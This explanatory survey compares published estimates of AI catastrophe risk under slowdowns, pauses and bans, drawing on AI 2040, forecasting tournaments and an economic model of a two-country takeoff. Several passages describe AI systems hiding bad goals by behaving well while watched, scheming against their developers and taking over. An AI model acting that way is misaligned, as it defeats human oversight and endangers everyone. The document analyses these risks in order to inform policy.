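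### AI 2040 and its authors' odds

Greenblatt and five others wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that describes a version of Plan A in detail. The American nonprofit's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, but it is also meant to predict what would follow if governments took its advice. At the launch, the AI Futures Project called it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

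In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 the United States proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, admit each other's inspectors and stop training new models while they set up a monitoring system. Research then resumes in public view. By 2035 AI systems match top human experts in every field, and the countries pause again to use those systems to study how to make AI trustworthy. They wait until 2040 to move on toward superintelligence. The scenario is a controlled slowdown with two pauses and no permanent ban.

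Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Even if it happens, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe is safe.

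Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic about the current path. He thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on humanity, and when asked whether people would solve the problem in time, he said no. He did think they would probably solve it with enough time, "if we do Plan A really well". He therefore compares the two paths, but in that interview he didn't give a number for the current one, only "more likely than not". His more optimistic estimate also assumes that people would carry out the plan with a good deal of competence.

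*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consulting firm, reports Eli Lifland's estimates for the other plans, from a supplement he wrote. Lifland estimates each plan's chance of avoiding AI takeover, assuming that the United States attempts it from early 2029. Each figure is his median across the different ways the attempt could go, and he says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. The table subtracts his figures from 100% to give the chance of takeover, for comparison with Greenblatt's 2025 estimates.

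| Plan | Greenblatt, takeover risk (2025) | Lifland, takeover risk (2026) | Lifland, chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | 7% | 28% | 42% |
| B: US secures a longer lead | 13% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: US regulation, no sabotage | – | 55% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| D: near-full-speed race | 45% | 75% | 10% |
| E: almost no safety effort | 75% | – | – |

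The plan letters match only roughly. In AI 2040, for example, Plan B means sabotaging China's AI program by cyberattack or physical force. But both men estimate the risk under an international slowdown (Plan A) and under something close to a race (Plan D). Greenblatt's estimate is 38 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan D, a reduction of 84%. Lifland's is 47 points lower, a reduction of 63%.

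Greenblatt and Lifland disagree more about which step reduces the risk most. In Greenblatt's estimates, the largest reduction from Plan D upward comes when a company decides to spend a few months' lead on safety, and the final step from Plan B to Plan A removes only six percentage points. In Lifland's, the company's decision removes 15 points and the final step removes 22. Someone who shares Greenblatt's 2025 view could reasonably put most of their effort into making companies more careful. On Lifland's figures, the chance of takeover is still 60% even if companies behave well voluntarily, so it is hard to do without a treaty.

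The other authors' estimates differ even more. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 90%, while Greenblatt puts it at 45%, the same as in 2025. For the scenario's version of Plan C, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who led the project, say roughly 70%, and Greenblatt says about 20%.

Under Plan A, the individual authors' estimates of takeover range only from 19% to 30%. If Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are both in that range, the slowdown lowers Kokotajlo's estimate by at least 60 percentage points and Greenblatt's by at most 26. They recommend the same policy but disagree by a factor of two or more about how much it would help.

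Greenblatt's figure for Plan A would also have risen from 7% to at least 19%, which is about what he gives Plan C. The two figures may not be for quite the same thing, because the later estimates for Plan A include attempts that go badly. That could also explain why Kokotajlo's 15% for catastrophe is lower than any of the authors' estimates for takeover alone, though a catastrophe ought to be at least as likely as one of its causes. If so, 7% and 15% are estimates of the risk if a slowdown works, while 19% to 30% is the risk of attempting one, which a government would have to do without knowing whether it would work.

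The two sources also differ on the odds that Plan A happens. Hamamoto gives 3% to 15%. 80,000 Hours gives a higher range, 5% to 20%, perhaps because it covers anything similar to Plan A. All five authors who gave odds thought Plan D was the most likely path, at 25% to 50%.

The 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A. Hamamoto's guide first reported it as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, and a later version corrected this. Given a 3% to 15% chance that Plan A happens, the chance that it both happens and leads to a great future is about 1% to 6%.

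The last column of the table gives the chance of a great future, which avoiding takeover doesn't guarantee. Under Plan A, Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future, which leaves a 30% chance that humans keep control but end up with a worse future than they could have had. The authors worry particularly about a few people using AI to seize power, and about a war between countries that fear being left behind. By Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points and the chance of a great future by 32.

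### What the AI 2040 figures leave out

AI 2040 also describes an actual ban. In its Plan S, for "shut it all down", a global agreement stops frontier AI from becoming more capable for at least a few years, with no fixed end. Lifland's table has no numbers for this plan. Hamamoto reports that the authors have some sympathy for the idea and accept that it could turn out better than their own plan, but that they expect such an agreement to collapse within about a decade and the race to resume. Kokotajlo said he might change his mind if he became convinced that countries could sustain a deal for decades.

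Whether a ban would carry less risk than Lifland's 28% for Plan A depends partly on how likely the ban is to hold. Suppose the risk of takeover is 10% if the ban holds until the safety work is done, and 75% if it fails and the world returns to Plan D. Ignoring any added background risk, the ban would need about a 72% chance of holding to bring the total below 28%. If the years gained before it failed lowered the later risk from 75% to 60%, it would need about a 64% chance.

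The ban beats Plan D if it has any chance of holding, provided that failure leaves the world no worse off than before. For Plan A at least, Kokotajlo expects a collapsed deal to be "at least not worse" than no deal, partly because scientists would have learned more about AI in the meantime. The same figures can therefore support choosing a ban over a race and choosing a controlled slowdown over a ban.

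The scenario also assumes an unusually good American government. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America "makes only good choices" in the story because the authors decided it would. Other countries behave as the authors expect them to in reality, and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. The assumption suits a document meant to show what success could look like, but it means the happy ending isn't a forecast of what a treaty would do under an ordinary government.

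Lifland's estimates are better in this respect, because he averages over good and bad attempts. He also asks what happens if the United States attempts each plan from 2029, which comes close to imagining an intervention but doesn't specify what kind of government makes the attempt. A president who seeks a verified slowdown with China is probably more worried about AI than one who promises light regulation, and might handle an emergency better even if the talks failed. Some of Lifland's 47 points could come from that difference between presidents.

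The estimates for Plan C+ bear on whether it would help for one country to slow down alone. Critics of the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in Congress said that China would carry on developing AI. Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 55% under domestic regulation, against 75% in a race, so he thinks one country can reduce the risk considerably by itself. Plan C+ is far milder than a ban, since it calls for a slowdown of at least two months, along with measures such as export controls.

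Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to pace the US frontier* why slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models and can steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy. In AI 2040, the international deal comes before any serious domestic regulation, but the later post suggests that it may be better to start with domestic regulation. Kokotajlo agrees, and thinks China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the downsides.

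### Near-certain doom

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose what goals a system ends up with. Good behavior in training is weak evidence of good goals, because systems with many different goals would behave well while people were watching. A superintelligence with a strange goal would have a use for the energy and materials that humans depend on and would be able to take them, leaving humanity no chance to learn from the mistake and try again.

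The book's estimate provides at most half of the comparison, because it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, which might not happen even without a ban. P(doom | no ban) also depends on the chance that somebody succeeds in building it, and P(doom | ban) on the chance that somebody does so anyway, in secret or after the ban collapses. If those chances were 90% and 40%, and doom almost certainly followed in either case, the ban would lower the risk by about 50 percentage points. If the book's central claim is right, whether a ban would help depends on whether it would stop people from building superintelligence.

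Confounding matters less for this claim than for the other estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares think that careful developers in well-governed countries would fail just as reckless ones would, so their claim depends little on which kind of world one imagines. Competence still matters for whether governments could enforce a ban.

At this end of the range, a failed ban also does little harm, because the risk can't rise much further. For example, the risk might be 97% without a ban, and a ban might cut the AI risk to 10% if it holds, raise it to 99% if it fails, and add two points of background risk either way. The ban would then need less than a 5% chance of holding to break even. In the previous section's first example, where the risk without a ban was 30%, a failed ban did more harm, so the ban needed a 40% chance of holding.

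Greenblatt's 7% is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of near-certain extinction, because Plan A is also meant to end in advanced AI. They could both be right, since Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about current methods and Plan A's ten years might produce better ones. Alexander describes a best case in which researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI that they can prove to be safe. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely researchers are to find better methods in ten years and how well anyone could tell whether they had.

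Yudkowsky and Soares both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose governance researchers have compared several policies without giving probabilities. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them.
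- **US national project:** the American government races to build advanced AI and to take control of its development worldwide.
- **Light touch:** governments regulate about as little as they do today.
- **Threat of sabotage:** countries hold back one another's AI projects by sabotaging them or threatening to.

Barnett and Scher prefer the first of the four futures and consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the other three. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls their plan the broadest published, because it covers how to get a good outcome in each of the four futures instead of relying on one.

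A ranking compares outcomes with and without a halt but doesn't measure the difference between them. It can't show how much danger would remain under a halt, or how likely a halt must be to last before it is worth attempting. The scenarios also differ in much more than whether AI development stops. Countries that have built a worldwide off switch have shown that they can cooperate, unlike the countries in the sabotage scenario. MIRI's governance researchers accept that an agreement to prevent superintelligence would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does.

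### Low estimates, and dangers other than takeover

The philosopher William MacAskill has put the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, at 2.6%, and the risk from other uses of AI at about 8%. He gives no matching figures for a world with a ban, so his estimates don't show whether a ban would lower either risk. But the split between the two risks matters to what a ban could do.

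If a pause gave researchers time to solve alignment completely and changed nothing else, it would remove 2.6 percentage points of risk on MacAskill's figures and leave about 8. If the pause also added two points of background risk, the net reduction would be about half a point. A ban that kept anyone from having very powerful AI could also remove much of the remaining 8 points, but only while it lasted.

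Charbel Raphael also thinks AI takeover is the smaller danger, though his numbers are much higher. He puts the chance of humans gradually losing influence, or of extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, at about 40%. He puts the chance of AI systems scheming against their developers at 20%, and the chance of a direct takeover once developers have taken precautions at about 10%. Greenblatt's table includes only takeover, so it would leave out most of what worries Charbel Raphael. A slowdown that kept humans in charge of AI would look like a success in the table even if it gave a few people power over everyone else.

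AI 2040 tries to deal with this by making research public and letting dozens of companies catch up, so that no single company or government has a large lead. Kokotajlo thinks this would make Plan A worth doing even for someone who didn't fear losing control of AI, though he concedes that Plan S might be even better at preventing a concentration of power. The effect of a slowdown on these dangers therefore depends heavily on who runs it and what it lets them do, which is hard to tell from the words "pause" and "ban".

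Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who is not the Barnett at MIRI, puts P(doom) at about 4% within 30 years and is skeptical of pausing. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he warned that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. His 4% is an unconditional estimate, so it isn't directly comparable to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, which assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. The two views would still be very far apart after correcting for this difference.

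Barnett doesn't pair the 4% with an estimate for a world that pauses. If a slowdown cut his risk by 84%, as Greenblatt's 2025 figures suggest, it would remove about 3.4 percentage points, and if it cut the risk by 63%, as Lifland's suggest, it would remove 2.5. Barnett could accept either estimate as fair and still oppose a slowdown if he thought the delay would add three or four points of risk from other causes.

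## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Surveys and forecasting tournaments include many more people than the few researchers who have published estimates for several policies. But most collect only a single unconditional probability of doom, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half was between 14% and 50%.

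The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The 25% is therefore not quite a P(doom), and it comes from people who mostly chose their careers because they think the danger is large. One critic guessed that the guests represented only about 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organizers also asked which risks and fields deserved more resources, and one respondent wanted to add a slowdown or pause as a separate category. But nobody had to estimate how much a pause would lower the risk.

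*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much broader survey, conducted in the fall of 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

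Small changes in wording made a large difference to the forecasts. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, though the two questions mean almost the same thing. Grace and colleagues also asked whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, and the researchers they surveyed disagreed. That comes close to asking about a pause, but a preference for slower progress doesn't show how much risk slowing down would remove.

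Estimates may differ partly because some experts don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% of whom had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, people who studied one another's arguments for long enough should come to agree.

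### Forecasts with and without a pause

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction by AI before 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting near-term events, gave 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an FRI project that brought together 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics" in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters.

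Skeptics and concerned participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, beginning before 2100. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in video calls, and could summarize each other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

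It isn't obvious which group to believe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* commented that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. But those records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, not 77. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected AI to win gold in 2035 and the experts had expected it in 2030.

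The project's conditional forecasts are more useful here. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. Among other candidates, they considered enforced international agreements to stop or pause AI capabilities research for at least six months. They spent about ten minutes estimating how likely this was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

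Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for the other half of the comparison. They calculated it from each person's other answers:

P(doom | no pause) = [P(doom) − P(pause) × P(doom | pause)] / [1 − P(pause)]

Someone who puts the overall risk at 25%, the chance of a pause at 5% and the risk with a pause at 9% must put the risk without one at about 25.8%. That is close to the overall figure because they consider a pause so unlikely.

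The table gives each group's medians for the pause and five other events. The researchers calculated each median separately, so a row doesn't show any one person's answers or fit the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of six months or more | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
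| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| US and China join an AI safety organization that sets and verifies standards | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| US adopts at least five of 12 proposed AI policies | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
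| Major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

The concerned group put the risk about 13 percentage points lower with a pause than without one, a reduction of almost 60%. That is a large reduction to expect from a six-month pause, but six months was only the minimum set by the question, and some participants may have imagined a much longer pause. Confounding probably widens the gap too. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took account of what each event would reveal about the world, so the 13 points don't measure the effect of pausing.

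The skeptics' reduction was only 0.01 points because they saw so little risk to remove. Even that reduction may partly reflect the 2100 deadline, since a pause could lower a skeptic's estimate simply by delaying the danger past that date. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, but too late to threaten humanity before 2100. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters within the next thousand years, including AI halving the population or making people miserable.

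The war figures suggest that how governments obtain a ban also matters. If the concerned group's figures measure the effect of war on AI risk, an attempt to impose a ban that raised the chance of a long war between major powers by ten percentage points would add about two percentage points to AI risk.

The participants' revisions to their estimates cast some doubt on their conditional answers. The concerned group often expected to change their estimates little if governments adopted particular AI policies. Yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six cited the political response to AI as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt had come to seem more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues note that these revisions seem inconsistent with the small changes the group expected.

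### What makes a question informative

FRI ranked these questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. If C is the event and U the catastrophe, the formula is:

Value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. The researchers then divide the result by the value of a perfect question, meaning one whose answer would reveal for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe.

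The pause question scored 0.27% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 0.00% for the median skeptic. A pause can score low even if it would substantially reduce the risk, because the score also depends on how likely the pause is. For the forecaster in the earlier example, who expects a pause to lower the risk from 25.8% to 9%, the question would score about 0.8% of the maximum. If the same forecaster thought a pause had an even chance of happening, the score would be about 5.5%. The pause would be no more effective, but the forecaster would learn more from finding out whether it happened. A government choosing a policy needs the difference between the risk estimates with and without a pause, which the score alone doesn't show.

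The same caution applies to FRI's next project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to find the best early signs of danger. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk of AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They asked each person to name events that would change their estimate of this risk, and then to estimate the risk if those events happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events and estimates.

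The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters answered them. On average, the questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One of those popular questions, about restrictions on computing power, scored only 0.13% of the maximum. The superforecasters may have expected restrictions to make little difference, or they may have already been fairly sure whether they would happen.

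### Would a disaster help?

Cappelen and colleagues considered an AI disaster that frightens governments one of the more plausible routes to a ban. FRI's participants estimated how such a disaster would change the risk of a worse one.

In the deadliest version, AI kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage within three days. It then kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion of damage within three years. After spending about an hour on the question, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 17% if this happened and 23.4% if it didn't. Concerned participants thought deaths on this scale would provoke a strong response, which would lower the risk by more than the evidence of AI's danger would raise it.

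The skeptics moved in the opposite direction, from 0.1% to 1.3%. They had expected AI to remain fairly harmless for years and society to react well to early signs of trouble, so two escalating disasters would contradict both expectations. They gave such disasters only a 0.25% chance.

The concerned group's answer of 17% is shaky, however. When they had spent only ten minutes on the question, they put the risk at 37% if the disasters happened. Rosenberg and colleagues cite this change as a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts like these are robust. Individual answers also varied widely. Even with an hour to think, one participant said 6% and another 90%.

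The concerned group's estimate was 32% if a single event killed more than 10,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, and 22% if no such event happened. A smaller disaster might show that AI is dangerous without making governments act. But participants spent only ten minutes on this question, and the same group's first answer to the question about a deadlier event was also high, so the difference between the answers to the two questions could come from the time spent on them.

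Experts in the conditional trees project thought "administrative disempowerment" would be a sign of greater danger, even though it need not kill anyone. In such an event, AI systems deprive many people in a country of something important, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. FRI's researchers suggested that this might not provoke a useful reaction, or might be especially hard to recover from. They also warned that only four to six experts had answered each question.

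The response to an AI disaster seems to matter more than the death toll. For the superforecasters, the most informative question combined large-scale deaths from AI with an ineffectual response, and it scored 6.3% of the maximum. A campaigner who expects a disaster to lead to a ban is therefore relying on governments to respond well just after they failed to prevent the disaster.

### Betting on the end of the world

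Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened FRI's questions to the public. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users estimate the chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then estimate it twice for each of four events, first assuming that the event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. The events are administrative disempowerment, rapid growth in revenue from AI, a developer having to shut down an AI system that seeks power, and mass deaths followed by an inadequate response. This is the kind of comparison needed to judge a ban, but none of the four events is a pause, treaty or ban.

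Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, usually give traders a financial reason to be accurate, but not about extinction. Nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out, so even someone certain of doom has no reason to hold it to the end. They might buy it to sell later to a more frightened trader, but then the price reflects how frightened traders are expected to be as well as the expected risk. Alternatively, someone who expects extinction could take money now from someone who doesn't, and repay it with interest if humanity survives. This works between two people who trust each other, but a bet about 2100 still ties up money for a lifetime.

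Traders in a market on doom given a pause get their money back if there is no pause. If the chance of a pause is 5%, a trader who spends weeks studying its effects has a 95% chance of earning nothing from the work. Nobody can ever check the difference between the price of this market and the price of one on doom without a pause, since only one of the two conditions can come true. That difference would in any case reflect a correlation rather than the effect of the policy.

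FRI avoided the payout problem in its pause question by paying participants for their time, but at most 22 people answered, and they directly estimated only one of the two probabilities being compared.

### Guesses without data

In autumn 2026, critics attacked the practice of giving such numbers at all. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data, but AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no comparable record to estimate from. Shendruk argues that surveying more experts doesn't help, because averaging baseless numbers gives another baseless number.

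Shendruk is right that no one can calculate P(doom) from past frequencies, and that the authority of a figure such as "10%" comes from the expert who gives it. But the same objection applies to low estimates such as 0.1%, so it gives no reason to assume that the risk is small. A government that decides against a ban is also acting on a guess about the danger, even if it never states that guess.

Harford worries more about what forecasts are for. People often make them to start a conversation, attract attention or improve their reputation. Even an accurate forecast can fail to help with a decision. Harford recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider that people might get it from laptops and game consoles. An unconditional P(doom) could be just as unhelpful to a legislator, however accurate it is.

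Harford points out that the AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook also predict losses as small as a thousand lives. People can check whether those forecasts come true, which may reveal something about the larger risks. Going from a thousand deaths to eight billion is still a large extrapolation, particularly if a small disaster makes people more careful.

Gowers tries to reason about the danger without settling on a number. He sorts the debate into layers: the first objections that come to mind, the standard replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. He realized that his own earlier arguments had mostly belonged to the first layer, including the argument that AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He remains too uncertain to recommend a position, but thinks that people who dismiss the risk should at least know the standard replies.

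Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%. He also reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist who left pure mathematics for AI safety, thinks a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. Tsimerman can compare the effects of these two actions without knowing the overall risk.

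The difference between two guesses can be more accurate than either guess. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high still measures weight loss correctly. Similarly, someone who overestimates how easily a superintelligence could kill everyone will overestimate the risk both with and without a ban, and some of the error cancels when they subtract one guess from the other.

The errors in the two estimates cancel more when they are more closely correlated. If each estimate is typically wrong by ten percentage points and the errors are unrelated, the difference between the estimates is typically wrong by about 14 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, that falls to about 4.5 points. When both estimates have the same typical error, the difference is more reliable than either estimate only if the correlation is above 0.5.

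The estimates with and without a ban largely share any errors about how hard AI is to control, how soon superintelligence could arrive, and what it could do. Errors about whether the ban would hold, how well people would use the time, and what would happen if it collapsed affect only the estimate with a ban. The difference between the two estimates is therefore most trustworthy when it comes from someone who is unsure about AI but has good reasons for their views about institutions.

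Answers to FRI's question about two escalating disasters show how unreliable an estimated difference in risk can be, even when the estimate of the risk itself is steady. The concerned group put the risk without the disasters at about 23% whether they spent ten minutes or an hour on the question. But their estimate of the disasters' effect changed from an increase of 14 points to a reduction of six.

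Not every comparison is as fragile as this one, in which forecasters had little evidence about how governments would react to an unprecedented disaster. Nobody has data on extinction by AI, but there is more evidence about some of the assumptions behind a ban. For example, historians can count how many arms treaties collapsed and how long the others lasted.

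## Mathematical models of a pause

People who estimate P(doom) usually publish a number without most of the reasoning behind it. A mathematical model makes the reasoning explicit. Its author specifies how dangerous AI is at each stage, how quickly safety research reduces the danger and who obeys the pause, then calculates the probability of catastrophe with and without a pause. The result is only as reliable as those inputs, but readers can change one and see how the result changes. In two models from autumn 2026, a well-timed pause removes most of the risk, while in an online calculator it makes catastrophe almost certain.

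### A leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries during the "takeoff", the most dangerous stretch of AI development. The takeoff begins when AI fully automates the engineering work of building AI, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country gets through it in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind, and about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries. In the model, "catastrophe" means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI during this period, so the results are closer to probabilities of AI takeover than of extinction.

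Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. It has two parts, and safety research shrinks both:

monthly hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the "safety yield" is the amount a month of research adds to it. In the main scenario, the leader's yield is 0.086 and the follower's is half that. At the leader's rate, a year of ordinary safety work makes every later model about 36% as dangerous as it would otherwise have been.

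A pause works well in this model because most of the danger comes late. Three-quarters of the leader's hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. A country that stops at the beginning has a model that isn't yet very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk. It can also move computing power from capability research to safety research, which roughly doubles the yield of the safety work. By Gan's figures, a year of this cuts the danger of every later model to about a ninth.

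| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

Gan adjusted the model so that the leader's own risk at full speed was 75% for both the slow and the faster takeoff. The slow takeoff spreads that risk over twice as many months, so its higher figures don't show that slower progress is more dangerous. Most of the risk that remains after a 36-month pause comes from the follower, whose safety research lags. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader during that pause, the remaining risk would fall from 10.3% to 1.5%.

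If both countries pause for only 12 months, the risk is 27%, barely lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The follower's cooperation is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause. A leader that pauses alone must restart within a year or lose its lead, but two countries that pause together can wait as long as both are willing. The second year of a joint pause lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points, the third by four, and the fourth by less than one.

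A joint pause is also the riskier plan if it might fail. Suppose that a 24-month agreement leaves a 6.7% risk if both sides keep it, and that failure immediately returns the world to a race with an 80% risk. The agreement then needs about a 70% chance of holding to bring the overall risk below the 29% that the leader could achieve by pausing alone.

### What happens when the first country finishes

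These reductions depend mostly on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends once either completes the takeoff, for example because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's program. If the follower instead continues until it also finishes, the risk is 99% in a race, 94% if the leader pauses alone, and 79% after a 24-month joint pause. The joint pause then lowers the risk by 20 percentage points instead of 73.

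Under this harsher assumption, the follower's safety work matters at least as much as the leader's pause. If nobody paused but the follower adopted half of the leader's safety advances, the risk would be 94%, the same as if the leader paused alone and the follower adopted none of them. If the leader paused and the follower adopted half of the advances, the risk would be 47%.

The follower also makes some domestic rules backfire. Lifland and colleagues propose several ways for the United States to slow its own companies, and their best guess at the ideal is a monthly cap on the existential risk each company may incur. They like it partly because it would slow development late, when smarter AI systems make extra time more useful. When Gan applies such a cap to the leader alone, the leader's risk falls from 75% to 65%, but the total risk rises from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down just as its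 models become dangerous, which gives the follower time to build models that are equally dangerous and less well understood.

Another of their proposals does better by reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which slows development throughout. With 25% for safety and 5% for capability research, the total risk is 41%, which is higher than the 29% from a lone pause but about half the risk in a race.

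### The examples behind the numbers

Most of Gan's important inputs come from Lifland and colleagues, who offered them "for the sake of example". They supposed that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75% risk of AI takeover. Strict outside assessments of each company's risk might lower that to about 40%. They estimated that China was four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

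Gan then chose the safety yield so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the leader's risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% was originally a guess about risk assessments, not about a pause. More importantly, Gan built this large reduction into the model, so the results can't be evidence that a pause would have that effect. Someone who thinks a year of safety research on early models would achieve almost nothing has no reason to change their mind.

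Given those inputs, the model does yield some results that weren't obvious. It shows how quickly the benefit of extra years runs out, and that capping one country's risk can increase everyone's. It also explains why a country that halts can stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. The follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so a six-month lead can take 12 months to close. Both figures come from the examples, but the mechanism itself makes the follower slow down.

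### Why compliance gets harder

The low risks for long joint pauses apply only if both countries comply. In Gan's model, complying becomes less attractive over time, even if neither side's AI improves.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The later a follower secretly broke the agreement, the more computing power it would have and the less time it would need to catch the leader. Catching up would take 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own program within that time.

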